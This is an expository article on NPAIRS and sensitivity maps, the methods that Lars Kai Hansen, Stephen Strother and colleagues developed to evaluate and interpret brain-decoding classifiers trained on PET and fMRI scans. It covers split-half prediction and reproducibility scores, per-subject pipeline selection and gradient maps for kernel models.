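# Lars Kai Hansen's interpretability work in neuroimaging: NPAIRS and sensitivity maps

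## Brain scans, learned models and the need for brain maps

NPAIRS and sensitivity maps are two methods for examining statistical models that infer from a brain scan what a person was doing in the scanner. NPAIRS scores a model on how well it predicts from scans that were not used to train it and how closely the brain maps from two independent halves of the data agree. A sensitivity map is an image of the brain that shows where a small change in the scan would change the model's output most. Both methods come from a collaboration that began in the 1990s between machine-learning researchers in Denmark and brain-imaging researchers in Minneapolis.

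Lars Kai Hansen, a physicist by training, has worked at the Technical University of Denmark since 1990. The university credits him on his staff page, *Lars Kai Hansen*, with the first decoding of brain states from the two main kinds of functional scan, PET in 1994 and fMRI in 1997. His main partner abroad was Stephen Strother, a medical physicist at the Veterans Affairs hospital in Minneapolis until 2001 and a senior scientist in Toronto from 2004 (Rotman Research Institute, 2019). In and around Copenhagen, Hansen worked with his doctoral student Niels Mørch, with Ulrik Kjems and Benny Lautrup, and with Claus Svarer and Olaf Paulson of the university hospital.

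### What the scanners measure

Positron emission tomography (PET) follows a radioactive tracer through the body. In the studies discussed here, the tracer was water containing oxygen-15. Blood carries it into the brain, so more of it reaches areas with more blood flow. Each decaying atom emits a positron, which annihilates with a nearby electron and produces two photons that travel in opposite directions. A ring of detectors around the head counts these pairs, and a computer uses the counts to reconstruct where the tracer was in the brain.

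Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) needs no injection. Its usual signal depends on haemoglobin having different magnetic properties with and without oxygen. When a patch of brain becomes more active, blood flow to it increases by more than its oxygen use does, and the signal rises. Wager, Hernandez and Lindquist (2011) stress in *Essentials of Functional Neuroimaging* that both techniques measure neural activity only indirectly.

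Either scanner produces a stack of small volume elements, called voxels, each with one number. A scan therefore enters a statistical model as a long list of numbers. Before any modelling, researchers align the scans, warp them onto a common brain template if the study has several subjects, often smooth the images a little and discard the voxels outside the brain. The whole chain from raw scan to final result is called the pipeline.

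fMRI and PET yield quite different data sets. An fMRI scanner can image the whole brain about every two seconds, for as long as the person lies still. The permissible radiation dose limits the number of PET scans per person, so Mørch (1998) concludes in *A Multivariate Approach to Functional Neuro Modeling* that PET studies have to pool several people, whose brains differ in shape and function.

### One voxel at a time, or all together

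The standard brain map of the 1990s came from statistical parametric mapping (SPM). The experimenter scans people in two conditions, such as rest and finger movement, and runs a separate t-test at every voxel. The test divides the difference between the voxel's average signals in the two conditions by an estimate of how much that difference would vary by chance. Voxels that pass a threshold are highlighted on an image of the brain. The test results themselves form the map, so interpreting them takes no further step.

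Hansen (2006), in *Multivariate strategies in functional magnetic resonance imaging*, explains that SPM models the probability of the scan *x* given the condition *g*, p(*x*|*g*), as a product of separate terms, one per voxel. This treats the voxels as independent of each other once the condition is fixed. But brain regions work together, and some differences between conditions can lie entirely in how voxels vary jointly. For example, the signals in two voxels might rise and fall together while a person rests, but move in opposite directions during a task. If each voxel has the same average in both conditions, comparing averages voxel by voxel will find no difference, even though the relationship between the two signals distinguishes the conditions.

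Hansen and his collaborators reversed the question and modelled p(*g*|*x*), the probability of the condition given the whole scan. Such a model is a classifier. It adjusts its internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) until its outputs match the known labels of a set of scans, and can then assign a label such as "rest" or "finger movement" to a new scan. The simplest version multiplies each voxel's value by a weight, adds up the results and chooses a label according to whether the total is above or below a threshold. People soon called this mind reading. Hansen notes that another group had already used a neural network in 1992 to separate the PET scans of Alzheimer's patients from those of healthy people. The Danish group wanted to identify the task a person was doing during the scan rather than diagnose a disease.

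A predicted label alone is of little use to a neuroscientist, because the experimenter chose the task and already knows whether the subject was moving a finger. The neuroscientist wants to know which parts of the brain allowed the model to tell, so the model has to yield a map. Hansen and Rieger, in *Interpretability in intelligent systems*, recall that SPM was the dominant approach when this work began, and that those who visualized neural networks very much wanted to produce images to match it. SPM's dominance lasted. Strother, Oder and colleagues (2010), in *The NPAIRS Computational Statistics Framework for Data Analysis in Neuroimaging*, wrote that most fMRI work still rested on simple voxel-by-voxel models, despite a surge of interest in classifiers.

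### Forty thousand voxels, a few hundred scans

A model that uses all voxels together has far more variables than scans to learn from. After voxels outside the brain were removed, a typical data set of the time had more than 40,000 voxels per scan and at most a few hundred scans. This makes the problem ill-posed, meaning that the data do not determine a unique solution.

Two scans of a brain with only three voxels can be drawn as two arrows in three-dimensional space, which together span a plane. The data contain no information about the direction at right angles to that plane. A linear model with weights *w* gives the output *w*·*x* for a scan *x*. Adding to *w* any vector *u* at right angles to all the scans leaves the outputs unchanged, because *u*·*x* is zero for every scan. With 40,000 voxels and 240 scans, the weights can change like this in at least 39,760 independent directions. Infinitely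 many models therefore fit the scans equally well, and their weights can look completely different when drawn as brain maps.

The usual first remedy is principal component analysis. It finds the pattern of voxels along which the scans vary most, then the pattern that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on, with each pattern uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Each pattern is an image, called an "eigenimage", and a scan can be described by a short list of numbers for how much of each eigenimage it contains. Since 240 scans can span at most 240 dimensions, 240 numbers per scan are enough to describe the scans without loss.

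This reduces the problem but does not remove it. A linear model with as many adjustable weights as there are linearly independent scans can reproduce any set of labels, even labels assigned by coin toss. Such a model overfits, meaning that it matches accidental features of the scans it was fitted to and then does badly on others. It needs further constraints, such as keeping only the first few components, and it is not obvious how many to keep.

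In *Generalizable Patterns in Neuroimaging*, Hansen, Larsen and colleagues (1999) used held-out data to choose the number of components. They took 624 fMRI scans of one slice through the brain of a person who alternately rested and tapped the fingers of the left hand against the thumb. They fitted the components on 300 scans drawn at random, measured how probable the other 324 were under the fitted model, and repeated this ten times. Eight components did best. In a second data set, from a subject looking at a flashing checkerboard, three did best. The five strongest components in the finger-tapping data consisted mostly of hot spots one to four voxels across, which Hansen and colleagues took for blood vessels. Only the sixth showed the motor area of the right hemisphere, which controls the left hand, so an analyst who kept just the two or three strongest components would have discarded the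 finger movement. A formula for estimating the error without held-out scans led to a choice of more than twenty components, which did about as badly on the held-out scans as one or two.

One choice of classifier for the compact scans is Fisher's linear discriminant, which picks the weighted sum that puts the averages of the two classes as far apart as possible relative to the scatter within each class. The weights are proportional to *S*⁻¹(*m*₁ − *m*₂), where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two class averages and *S* is the covariance matrix within classes. When voxels outnumber scans, *S* has no inverse, which is another reason to compute the components first. Because it compares averages, the discriminant fails on the imaginary pair of voxels above, just as the t-test does.

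An artificial neural network can represent such joint effects. *Visualization of Neural Networks Using Saliency Maps* (Mørch, Kjems and colleagues, 1995) applied a network to PET scans. The network's output is W₁ tanh(*w*₁·*v*) + W₂ tanh(*w*₂·*v*) + …, where *v* is the scan in component form and each term is a "hidden unit". The function tanh is roughly a straight line near zero and flattens out on both sides, so sums of these terms can produce curved boundaries between the classes, while the discriminant can produce only a flat one.

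Making a model more flexible tends to reduce its bias but increase its variance. Bias is the error that remains, however much data the model is given, because the model is too rigid to represent the true relation. Variance is the error that arises because the fitted model depends on which scans were in the training set. Linear models tend to have more bias, and neural networks more variance.

### The 1997 comparison

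If this account is right, which model is better should depend on the amount of data. A rigid model's weights stabilize after a few examples, and then it stops improving. A flexible model does worse with few examples but better with many, so the two learning curves, which plot error on new scans against the number of training scans, should cross. Mørch, Hansen and colleagues tested this on real scans in their 1997 paper *Nonlinear versus Linear Models in Functional Neuroimaging*.

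Mørch and colleagues used two data sets from studies of left-handed finger-to-thumb tapping at one tap a second. The PET data had 240 scans, eight from each of 30 subjects (four at rest and four while tapping). The fMRI data had 576 scans from a single subject, in eight runs of 72. They randomly set aside a fixed test set from each data set (100 PET scans, 200 fMRI scans) and drew training sets of increasing size from the rest, 25 of each size for PET and 20 for fMRI. They fitted a Fisher discriminant and a neural network to every training set and counted how often each mislabelled the test scans.

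On the PET data, the linear classifier made fewer errors with small training sets. The curves crossed at around 60 examples, after which the network made fewer errors and its curve levelled off lower. (Since the draws were with replacement, 60 examples contain about 49 different scans on average.) The fMRI curves crossed too. The bias-variance account predicts both results, and even then an ordinary PET study could easily collect 60 scans.

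Mørch and colleagues computed the principal components from all the scans, including the test scans, and say in a footnote that their error rates therefore apply only to the subjects in the data. The test scans were also chosen at random, and with eight scans per person, nearly everyone in the PET study must have had scans in both the training and test sets. A flexible model may well benefit more than a rigid one from having seen the same brain before. If so, the crossing for new subjects would come later than 60, or might not come at all in a data set of this size. In the fMRI data, a test scan could also be a few seconds away from a training scan in the same run, and the blood response takes longer than that to die down.

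Hansen's 2006 review is stricter on the first point and computes principal components from the training scans alone. It also reports a later comparison on 1,210 fMRI scans of one visually stimulated subject, with five runs for training and five others for testing. The comparison used the same classifier throughout, a vote among the most similar training scans, and varied only how the scans were compressed. The classifier mislabelled 5% of the test scans with a nonlinear compression and 9% with principal components. The nonlinear method again did better, though again within a single brain. Mørch concluded in his thesis that no model is best everywhere and that a model's flexibility has to suit the size and complexity of the data set.

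### What there is to draw

The Fisher discriminant has limits, and the data may favour the network, but the discriminant is easy to display. Adding up its eigenimages, each multiplied by its weight, gives one image with one value per voxel, which applies in the same way to every scan.

The network has no such image. Each hidden unit has its own weights and so its own image, and how much that image matters depends on the scan. A small change in a voxel moves the output where tanh is steep but has almost no effect where tanh has flattened out. The images are also not unique, since reversing the signs of *w*₁ and W₁ together turns the first image into its negative without changing any prediction. By 1995, Mørch and colleagues had encountered this problem with networks fitted to 64 PET scans of 34,863 voxels each, and they computed a separate map of how much each voxel matters to the trained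 model. Later sensitivity maps do this with gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each voxel.

A map obtained in either way is still affected by the trouble with numbers. A model fitted to another sample of scans from the same experiment may predict just as well but produce a map with the activity in a different place. A low error rate on new scans cannot reveal this, because it measures only how well the model predicts the labels. Strother and colleagues call the reproducibility of a model's parameters a neglected issue in predictive modelling and consider it indispensable for brain mapping. NPAIRS therefore splits the data in half, fits a model to each half and compares the two maps directly.

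## How NPAIRS measures prediction and reproducibility together

Nobody knows the true pattern of activity in a real scan, so researchers cannot check a brain map against it. Instead, they usually test a method by adding artificial activity to chosen voxels, then counting how many of those voxels the method finds and how many others it reports by mistake. Plotting one count against the other as the threshold varies gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. In *Plurality and resemblance in fMRI data analysis*, Lange, Strother, Hansen and colleagues (1999) tested nine methods on simulated activity added to scans of a resting person, and then on real activity.

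A method that does well on simulated scans will do well on real ones only if the simulation resembles a brain. In *An Automated, Adaptive Framework for Optimizing Preprocessing Pipelines in Task-Based Functional MRI*, Churchill, Spring and colleagues (2015) still thought that simulations were less complex than real brain networks. They added that the response to a task varies between people and between sessions, so there is no single correct pattern to simulate.

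NPAIRS doesn't need a known answer because it uses two quantities that researchers can measure on real scans, prediction and reproducibility. The reproducibility measure came from Strother's group. Earlier studies had checked only whether peaks above a threshold reappeared. *Activation Pattern Reproducibility* (Strother et al., 1997) instead plotted each voxel's value in one map against its value in another. If a voxel has the value 3.1 in one map and 2.9 in the other, the maps nearly agree at that voxel, but applying a threshold of 3 would make them appear to disagree.

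The measure of prediction came from statistical learning, where testing a model on held-out data is routine. Hansen and Strother had already tested models this way on brain scans, for instance in the 1997 comparison of linear and nonlinear models. The combination of prediction and reproducibility appeared in a short conference paper, *The quantitative evaluation of functional neuroimaging experiments* (2000), by Strother, Anderson and colleagues including Kjems and Hansen. A full-length paper with the same main title followed in 2002.

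NPAIRS stands for "nonparametric prediction, activation, influence, and reproducibility resampling". "Activation" refers to the brain maps, and "influence" to each subject's effect on the result. "Resampling" means that the analyst repeatedly divides the same data, and "nonparametric" means that the scores come from these divisions instead of from an assumed probability distribution. The 2002 NPAIRS paper applied the method to twelve sets of PET scans, each from eight people performing a motor task. In a companion paper, Kjems, Hansen and colleagues (2002) measured prediction on four of the twelve sets as the number of training subjects grew. They used mutual information, which is how much a scan reduces the uncertainty about its label.

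### The split-half procedure

For a study with several subjects, the procedure that Strother and colleagues describe comes down to five steps:

1. Divide the subjects at random into two halves, keeping all of a person's scans together.
2. Fit the model to each half separately. This gives two fitted models and two brain maps.
3. Use each model to predict the labels of the scans in the other half. The average probability that the models give to the correct label is the prediction accuracy, *p*.
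4. Compute the correlation between the two maps across all voxels. This is the reproducibility, *r*.
5. Repeat with new random divisions, and take the mean or median of *p* and of *r*.

Because *p* is an average probability, it also reflects the model's confidence. If a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 for one scan and 0.6 for another, *p* is 0.75, whereas an error count would treat both scans as correct. With two equally common conditions, guessing gives a *p* of 0.5. There are 35 ways to split eight subjects into halves and 6,435 ways to split sixteen. Strother and colleagues used fifty splits in one of their analyses.

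In step 4, the same pattern can come out positive in one half and negative in the other, because the sign of a discriminant's map is arbitrary. With more than two conditions, each half also produces several maps in no fixed order. Strother and colleagues therefore fit the model once to all the data and use the result as a reference for flipping and reordering the maps from the halves. This matching tends to make *r* positive, so a value slightly above zero is poor evidence of a shared pattern.

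The halves have to be equal because *r* depends on the noise in both maps. If one map came from fourteen people and the other from two, *r* would mostly reflect the noise in the second map. The halves also must not overlap. Leave-one-out testing, a common alternative, trains on everyone except one person. With sixteen subjects, any two of its training sets have fourteen people in common, so their maps would largely agree even if they contained nothing but those people's peculiarities. Half the data is the most that two equal training sets can have without sharing anyone. However, each model then learns from fewer scans than in leave-one-out testing, which lowers *p*.

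Independence between the halves is just as important, because anything that recurs in both raises *r* as if it were signal. Neighbouring scans in a run share much of their noise, so randomly dividing single scans would put nearly the same noise in both halves. In a study of one person, the analyst can assign whole runs to each half. Churchill, Yourganov and colleagues (2012), in *Optimizing Preprocessing and Analysis Pipelines for Single-Subject fMRI*, had to use the two halves of a single run, which they call "pseudo-independent".

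A recent study that did not use NPAIRS shows how much difference this can make. *How Reliable Is Individualized Functional-Network Attribution in Resting-State fMRI Cognitive Prediction* (2026) examined a model that predicts cognitive test scores from resting brain scans, and measured how consistently a person's prediction was attributed to the same brain networks. For 74 people with repeat visits, the reliability was about 0.93 between halves of one session but only about 0.61 between visits. Some of the drop may come from real changes in the brain between visits, and the model predicted poorly. Still, a high *r* from a single session is weak evidence that the next visit will produce the same map.

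In the 2010 version of NPAIRS, the two halves of the data are not completely separate, even when they are split by subject. The method first runs a principal component analysis on all the scans together and keeps about 30% of the components. This step does not use the labels, but it lets both halves influence which patterns the models can use.

### Turning two maps into one

NPAIRS also combines the two half-data maps into a single reproducible map. Suppose we plot each voxel as a point, with its value in one map on the horizontal axis and its value in the other on the vertical axis. If the maps agreed perfectly, all the points would lie on the diagonal, and disagreement scatters them to either side. We first standardize both maps, so that each has mean zero and variance one. Their correlation matrix is then

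*C* = [[1, *r*], [*r*, 1]].

Multiplying *C* by the vector (1, 1) gives (1 + *r*) times the same vector, and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1 − *r*) times that vector. So the eigenvalues of *C* are 1 + *r* and 1 − *r*, which are the variances of the cloud of points along the diagonal and perpendicular to it.

Suppose a voxel's two values are *a* = *s* + *e*₁ and *b* = *s* + *e*₂, where *s* is a signal common to both halves and *e*₁ and *e*₂ are independent noise of equal variance. The signal cancels in *a* − *b*, so the spread across the diagonal, 1 − *r*, is all noise. The spread along the diagonal, 1 + *r*, contains the same amount of noise, so the signal accounts for the remaining 2*r*. Strother and colleagues define a global signal-to-noise ratio as the square root of signal over noise, √(2*r*/(1 − *r*)), which is about 1.7 when *r* is 0.6 and about 2.8 when *r* is 0.8.

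A voxel's score in the reproducible map is its position along the diagonal, divided by the standard deviation of the noise:

*z* = ((*a* + *b*)/√2) / √(1 − *r*).

In a pair of maps with *r* = 0.6, a voxel with *a* = 2.0 and *b* = 1.6 has a position along the diagonal of 3.6/√2, or about 2.55. Dividing this by the standard deviation of the noise, √0.4 or about 0.63, gives a score of about 4.0. If the maps had correlated at only 0.2, the same voxel would have scored about 2.8. Scores for voxels without signal should roughly follow a normal distribution with standard deviation one, so 4.0 would be very unusual for noise. The final map averages the scores over all the divisions.

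This calculation works for any model that produces one number per voxel. The 2002 paper used it to put maps from voxel-by-voxel and multivariate analyses on a common scale, because their raw values were not comparable.

The formula can give a voxel a high score even when its values in the two halves differ greatly. A voxel with the values 3.6 and 0.0 has the same sum as the one above, so it also scores 4.0. The noise estimate comes from the whole brain, so a difference at one voxel barely affects that voxel's score. Averaging over many divisions helps if a few unusual subjects caused the high value, because they will fall in different halves across divisions. But a region that is noisier than the rest of the brain can still get scores that are too high.

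### Choosing between pipelines

A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other, and Churchill and Spring's group give two extreme examples. A model that ignores the scans and always produces the same map has an *r* of 1 but predicts nothing. A model that selects a few voxels closely tied to the task may predict almost perfectly yet have a low *r*, because its choice among the suitable voxels in each half of the data depends on noise.

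Real models show a milder version of this conflict, which follows from the trade-off between bias and variance. In one example, Strother and colleagues used a discriminant to distinguish scans of ten young adults doing memory tasks from scans in which the same adults only looked at a fixed point. In the four tasks shown, *r* was highest with 12 or 24 principal components, while *p* kept rising until the discriminant used between 64 and 108. Across their eighteen analyses, which included older groups, the models with the best prediction tended to have weaker maps, with fewer voxels scoring above 3. They suspected that optimizing for prediction favours sets of unreliable voxels.

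An analyst who has to choose one model therefore needs a rule for trading *p* against *r*. A perfect model would have *p* = 1 and *r* = 1, and Strother's group came to rank models by their distance from that point:

*D* = √((1 − *p*)² + (1 − *r*)²).

A pipeline with *p* = 0.90 and *r* = 0.60 is 0.41 from the ideal point (1, 1). A pipeline with *p* = 0.80 and *r* = 0.80 is only 0.28 from it, so it ranks higher even though it predicts less well.

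The equal weighting is a convention. In 2010 Strother and colleagues wrote that they had been "experimenting with" the distance, and the 2012 paper justifies it by calling the two measures equally important targets. But with two conditions, *p* runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1, while *r* starts from about 0. If we rescale *p* so that guessing scores 0, then 0.90 becomes 0.80 and 0.80 becomes 0.60, and the two pipelines have the same distance, 0.45. A researcher who cares mainly about diagnosis might reasonably prefer the first pipeline, and one who wants a map might prefer the second.

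LaConte, Anderson and colleagues (2003), in *The evaluation of preprocessing choices in single-subject BOLD fMRI*, extended NPAIRS from PET to fMRI. They treated the whole pipeline as one model, with the preprocessing steps among its settings. For each pipeline, they plotted a curve of *p* against *r* as the model's complexity varied. Spatial smoothing, which averages each voxel with its neighbours, improved the scores most. Removing slow drifts from the signal helped somewhat, and aligning the scans to correct for head movement made little difference. Smoothing also blurs the borders of active areas, but *r* does not measure this loss because both halves of the data are blurred alike.

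If an analyst chooses the best model using the same divisions of the data that supply its score, the score will be too high, because the winning model's lead is partly luck. Strother and colleagues acknowledged this bias in *p* in 2010, but they wanted only to compare pipelines and assumed that the bias was about the same for each. That argument is weaker when one approach can choose from thousands of options and another has only one, because luck then helps the first approach more.

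### A separate pipeline for each person

One pipeline may not suit every subject. *Evaluating fMRI Preprocessing Pipelines* (Strother, 2006) cites 2003 work by Shaw and colleagues in which the best amount of smoothing varied from subject to subject. Strother complained that researchers mostly chose software because it was available and familiar, and that 67 of 100 published data sets in a public archive had been processed with some version of the SPM package. Many researchers assumed that the exact choices did not matter, which he called "a largely untested scientific hypothesis". He wanted software that could try thousands of pipelines on each data set.

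The 2012 study tried 144 pipelines. Its 24 young volunteers drew lines in the scanner, either joining numbers in order (1-2-3) or alternating between numbers and letters (1-A-2-B). In a control condition, they traced a line to a dot and back. The easy comparison was between the joining tasks and tracing, and the hard one was between the two joining tasks. Churchill and colleagues then compared the best single pipeline for the whole group with the best pipeline for each person. Choosing a pipeline for each person raised *r* by 0.056 and *p* by 0.013 on average in the easy comparison, and by 0.242 and 0.138 in the hard one. In the hard comparison, some people whose scans had yielded almost nothing ended up with better scores than most of the group had before.

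Some improvement was bound to happen, since the best of 144 pipelines for one person will rarely be worse for that person than the group's choice. Agreement between people is a better test, because each person's pipeline was selected without using anyone else's scans, but the results were mixed. The overlap of active areas between two people (voxels active in both, divided by voxels active in either) rose for all 24 in the easy comparison and for 23 in the hard one. The correlation between whole maps, however, fell for 18 of the 24 in each comparison.

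Churchill and colleagues also used simulated scans to test whether choosing a pipeline for each subject produces false activity. On scans without any signal, it raised the false positive rate slightly, but the increase was smaller than the variation between locations. On scans with a weak signal, it detected more true activity than a fixed pipeline did. However, the simulated noise was well behaved and contained no head movement, which is where a flexible procedure is most likely to go wrong.

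Head movement caused trouble in the real scans. If a person's head moves each time the task begins, the movement predicts the task and recurs in both halves of the data, so it raises both *p* and *r*. One group of pipelines among the best for the hard comparison produced a rim of apparent activity around the edge of the brain, a typical sign of movement. Churchill and colleagues had to add a separate check to reject such pipelines. They also found that pipelines with statistically indistinguishable scores could produce significantly different maps. The 15 best pipelines for the easy comparison fell into three groups, and the 11 best for the hard one fell into five.

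The 2015 study is the stronger test. Churchill and colleagues scanned 27 people doing three tasks of at most three minutes each, and scanned 20 of them again, typically six months later. They tried 1,536 pipelines per run with a voxel-by-voxel model and 15,360 with a multivariate one, and chose a pipeline separately for each run. Compared with using a conservative pipeline with all the usual corrections for everyone, individual choice increased the overlap between people by a factor of 1.5 in a picture-recognition task, 2.3 in the line-drawing task and 3.0 in a test of sustained attention. It also increased the overlap between a person's first and second sessions. Using a single optimized pipeline for everyone gave intermediate results.

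Part of the gain in overlap may come from the size of the active areas. The conservative pipeline marked the fewest voxels as active, and larger areas overlap more by chance. Two random maps with 5% of voxels active have an expected overlap of about 0.03, against 0.11 if 20% are active. That would also fit the 2012 result, where overlap rose while correlation fell. The other check in the 2015 study does not have this problem. Churchill and colleagues tested how well the maps predicted people's speed or accuracy at the tasks, measures that had played no part in choosing the pipelines. This correlation improved significantly in five of the six combinations of task and model.

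The choice of pipeline remains unsettled. *HCP Multi-Pipeline* (2025), which describes a data set for studying the problem, cites a project in which 70 teams analysed the same fMRI scans to answer nine yes-or-no questions, and each team used a different pipeline. Recent work outside NPAIRS also combines prediction with reproducibility. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) compares artificial vision models by how well they predict people's brain responses to pictures. It uses repeated scans to find the components of the response that are predictable in independent sets of trials, then checks which of these components each model captures. Models with almost the same prediction accuracy captured different components.

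## How sensitivity maps show what a nonlinear model uses

A nonlinear model has no single image of weights for NPAIRS to compare. In *The Quantitative Evaluation of Functional Neuroimaging Experiments*, the 2002 companion paper to NPAIRS, Kjems, Hansen and colleagues instead used a sensitivity map, which averages each voxel's effect on the output over many scans. The map works for any model whose label probabilities vary smoothly with the scan. Zurada and colleagues had already used sensitivities of this kind in 1994 to find inputs that could be removed from a neural network.

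### From a derivative to a map

Suppose a fitted model gives a scan *x* the probability p(*g*|*x*) of belonging to its true condition *g*. For each voxel *j*, we take the derivative of the logarithm of this probability with respect to the voxel's value, square it and average over the scans:

*s*ⱼ = average of (∂ log p(*g*|*x*) / ∂*x*ⱼ)².

Kjems and colleagues average within each condition first and then across conditions, so a condition with many scans does not dominate. The derivative of a logarithm measures proportional change, so if it is 0.1 at some voxel, raising that voxel's value by 0.01 raises the probability by about 0.1% of its current value.

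For a linear model, the definition should give back the weights in some form, and it does. A linear logistic classifier computes the weighted sum *w*·*x* and converts it into a probability, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*w*·*x*)), for one condition, say finger movement. Rest gets the probability 1 − *p*. The derivative of log *p* is (1 − *p*)*w*ⱼ, and the derivative of log(1 − *p*) is −*p**w*ⱼ. Either way, its size is the size of the voxel's weight times *q*, the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. Squaring and averaging gives

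*s*ⱼ = *w*ⱼ² × (average of *q*²).

The second factor is the same for every voxel, so the map is the squared weights on a different scale. Take two voxels with weights 2 and −1, and two scans for which *q* is 0.2 and 0.4. The squared derivatives are 0.16 and 0.64 for the first voxel, and 0.04 and 0.16 for the second. They average 0.40 and 0.10, a ratio of four to one, like the squared weights. In *Visualization of nonlinear kernel models in neuroimaging by sensitivity maps*, a 2010 conference poster from Hansen's group, Rasmussen, Madsen and colleagues average over the model's own label probabilities instead of the true labels. This changes the common factor to the average of *p*(1 − *p*), but the map is still proportional to the squared weights.

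A sensitivity map depends on the scale of each voxel's signal. If one voxel's signal varies ten times as much as another's, it can have a smaller weight and still contribute more to the output. Standardizing every voxel before fitting the model removes this difference.

In a nonlinear model, the derivative of the model's raw output *f* replaces the weight *w*ⱼ, and this derivative varies from scan to scan. The factor *q* now affects the shape of the map, because it determines how much each scan counts. A scan with *q* = 0.4 counts 1,600 times as much as one with *q* = 0.01, so the map mostly reflects scans that are hard for the model to classify. Differentiating the raw output would remove this factor, and differentiating the probability would replace it with *q*(1 − *q*). Researchers have used all three versions. Gotsopoulos (2018) noted that there was still no rule of thumb for extracting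 such maps.

### Kernel models and their gradients

Much of the later work on sensitivity maps concerns kernel models, which classify a scan by its similarity to the training scans. Their output is

*f*(*x*) = Σᵢ *α*ᵢ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*) + *b*,

where *x*ᵢ is a training scan, *α*ᵢ is its fitted coefficient, *b* is a constant and the kernel *k* measures similarity. There is one coefficient per training scan, however many voxels the scans have. Support vector machines, kernel logistic regression and the kernel version of Fisher's discriminant all have outputs of this form but fit the coefficients differently.

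The simplest kernel multiplies two scans voxel by voxel and adds up the products. The model is then linear, and its weights form an ordinary brain map, Σ *α*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. A common nonlinear choice is the Gaussian kernel,

*k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*) = exp(−‖*x* − *x*ᵢ‖² / 2*h*²),

which is 1 for identical scans and falls towards 0 as they become more different. The width *h* sets how quickly it falls. Here the training scans no longer add up to one fixed image of weights, since their influence depends on how close they are to the scan in question. In *Robust Automated Detection of Microstructural White Matter Degeneration in Alzheimer's Disease*, the researchers had a support vector machine with this kernel and used sensitivity analysis for exactly that reason.

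The derivative takes only a few lines. The squared distance ‖*x* − *x*ᵢ‖² is the sum of the squared differences at all voxels, so its derivative with respect to voxel *j* is 2(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢⱼ), where *x*ᵢⱼ is the value of voxel *j* in training scan *i*. By the chain rule, the derivative of the kernel is *k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*)(*x*ᵢⱼ − *x*ⱼ)/*h*². Adding up the training scans gives

∂*f*/∂*x*ⱼ = (1/*h*²) Σᵢ *α*ᵢ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*)(*x*ᵢⱼ − *x*ⱼ).

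Everything on the right-hand side is available once the model has been fitted, including the training scans, their coefficients and the kernel width. The gradient over all voxels is an image, formed as a weighted sum of the differences between each training scan and the present scan, with the most similar scans counting most. One pass through the training scans gives the derivatives for all voxels, whereas altering the voxels one at a time would require running the model tens of thousands of times per scan.

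The formula also helps explain a result on the 2010 poster. Eight people tapped the fingers of the left or right hand, ten times each, and Rasmussen and colleagues trained three Gaussian-kernel classifiers to tell which hand was moving. A support vector machine reached a prediction accuracy of 99.1% and a map reproducibility of 0.86, and logistic regression reached 98.9% and 0.89. The third classifier, a relevance vector machine, sets most coefficients to zero. It predicted almost as well, at 98.0%, but its maps had a reproducibility of only 0.44. On the NPAIRS signal-to-noise measure, that is about 1.3, compared with 4.0 for logistic regression.

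On average, the relevance vector machine retained three of the 80 training scans, while the support vector machine retained 64. A gradient built from three difference images includes the noise in those scans, and training on the other half of the data retains a different three. Three scans were evidently enough to tell left from right, but a map needs averaging over more scans.

### Why the derivatives are squared

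The sign of a derivative shows whether raising the voxel's signal raises or lowers the model's output. Averaging signed derivatives over scans can hide voxels that a nonlinear model depends on, because positive and negative values can cancel. Suppose a model has two voxels and the output *f* = *x*₁*x*₂. Its derivative is *x*₂ for the first voxel and *x*₁ for the second. Over the four scans (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), each derivative is +1 twice and −1 twice, so the signed map is zero at both voxels. The squared derivatives all equal 1, so the squared map marks both voxels as important, but it doesn't show the direction of their effects.

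Computer scientists call this relation between two inputs "exclusive or" (XOR). The 2010 poster simulates it with four active brain regions. Regions A, B and D switched randomly between +1 and −1, and region C was set to A times the label, which was also +1 or −1. Multiplying A by C therefore recovers the label, although no region's average differs between the two conditions. B and D were included to prevent the model from finding A and C by their variability alone. With heavy noise added, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel classified 90% of the images correctly, and one with a linear kernel got 50%, the same as guessing.

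In a journal paper with the same title as the poster, Rasmussen, Madsen and colleagues (2011) studied the question using real fMRI scans of people looking at visual stimuli. They fitted three nonlinear classifiers: kernel logistic regression, the kernel Fisher discriminant and a support vector machine. For some ways of grouping the scans into classes, these models were flexible enough to do better than linear ones. The sensitivity map could display all three with little computation. For this paper, the researchers differentiated the raw output, not the log-probability.

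The experiment had four conditions: a blank screen, a flickering checkerboard on the left half, one on the right half, and one on both. Each half of the visual field projects to the opposite side of the brain, so the left board mainly activates the right visual cortex. Suppose we put "blank" and "both" in one class and "left" and "right" in the other. If the response to both boards is the sum of the responses to each, measured from the blank screen, then a linear output must satisfy

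*f*(left) + *f*(right) = *f*(blank) + *f*(both).

It therefore cannot be positive for both conditions in one class and negative for both in the other. Real brain responses do not add up exactly, so a linear model may have some signal for separating the classes, but much less than in an ordinary comparison.

### Recovering the direction of the effect

In a 2012 follow-up, *Visualization of Nonlinear Classification Models in Neuroimaging*, Rasmussen, Schmah and colleagues used this grouping to test whether maps could keep the signs. Six people saw each condition 12 times, for 15 seconds each time. The researchers averaged five scans from each block, which gave 48 images per person, each with 75,257 voxels. They then split the six people into two groups of three in all ten possible ways and fitted a kernel Fisher discriminant with a Gaussian kernel to each group.

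They gave the classifier two tasks. In one, it had to distinguish all four conditions, and *p* was 0.92, where guessing would give 0.25. In the other, it had to separate the two mixed classes, and *p* was 0.905, where guessing would give 0.5. They then computed several kinds of map from the fitted models and measured the reproducibility of each:

| Kind of map | *r*, four conditions | *r*, two mixed classes |
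|---|---|---|
| All scans, squared | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| One class, squared | not reported | 0.76 and 0.78 |
| One class, signed | 0.69 to 0.80 | 0.36 |
| One cluster within a class, signed | not needed | 0.53 to 0.61 |

The overall squared maps for the two tasks looked alike, with both highlighting the visual cortex, even though the tasks require different rules. A squared map can thus show where a model gets its information without showing how the model combines it.

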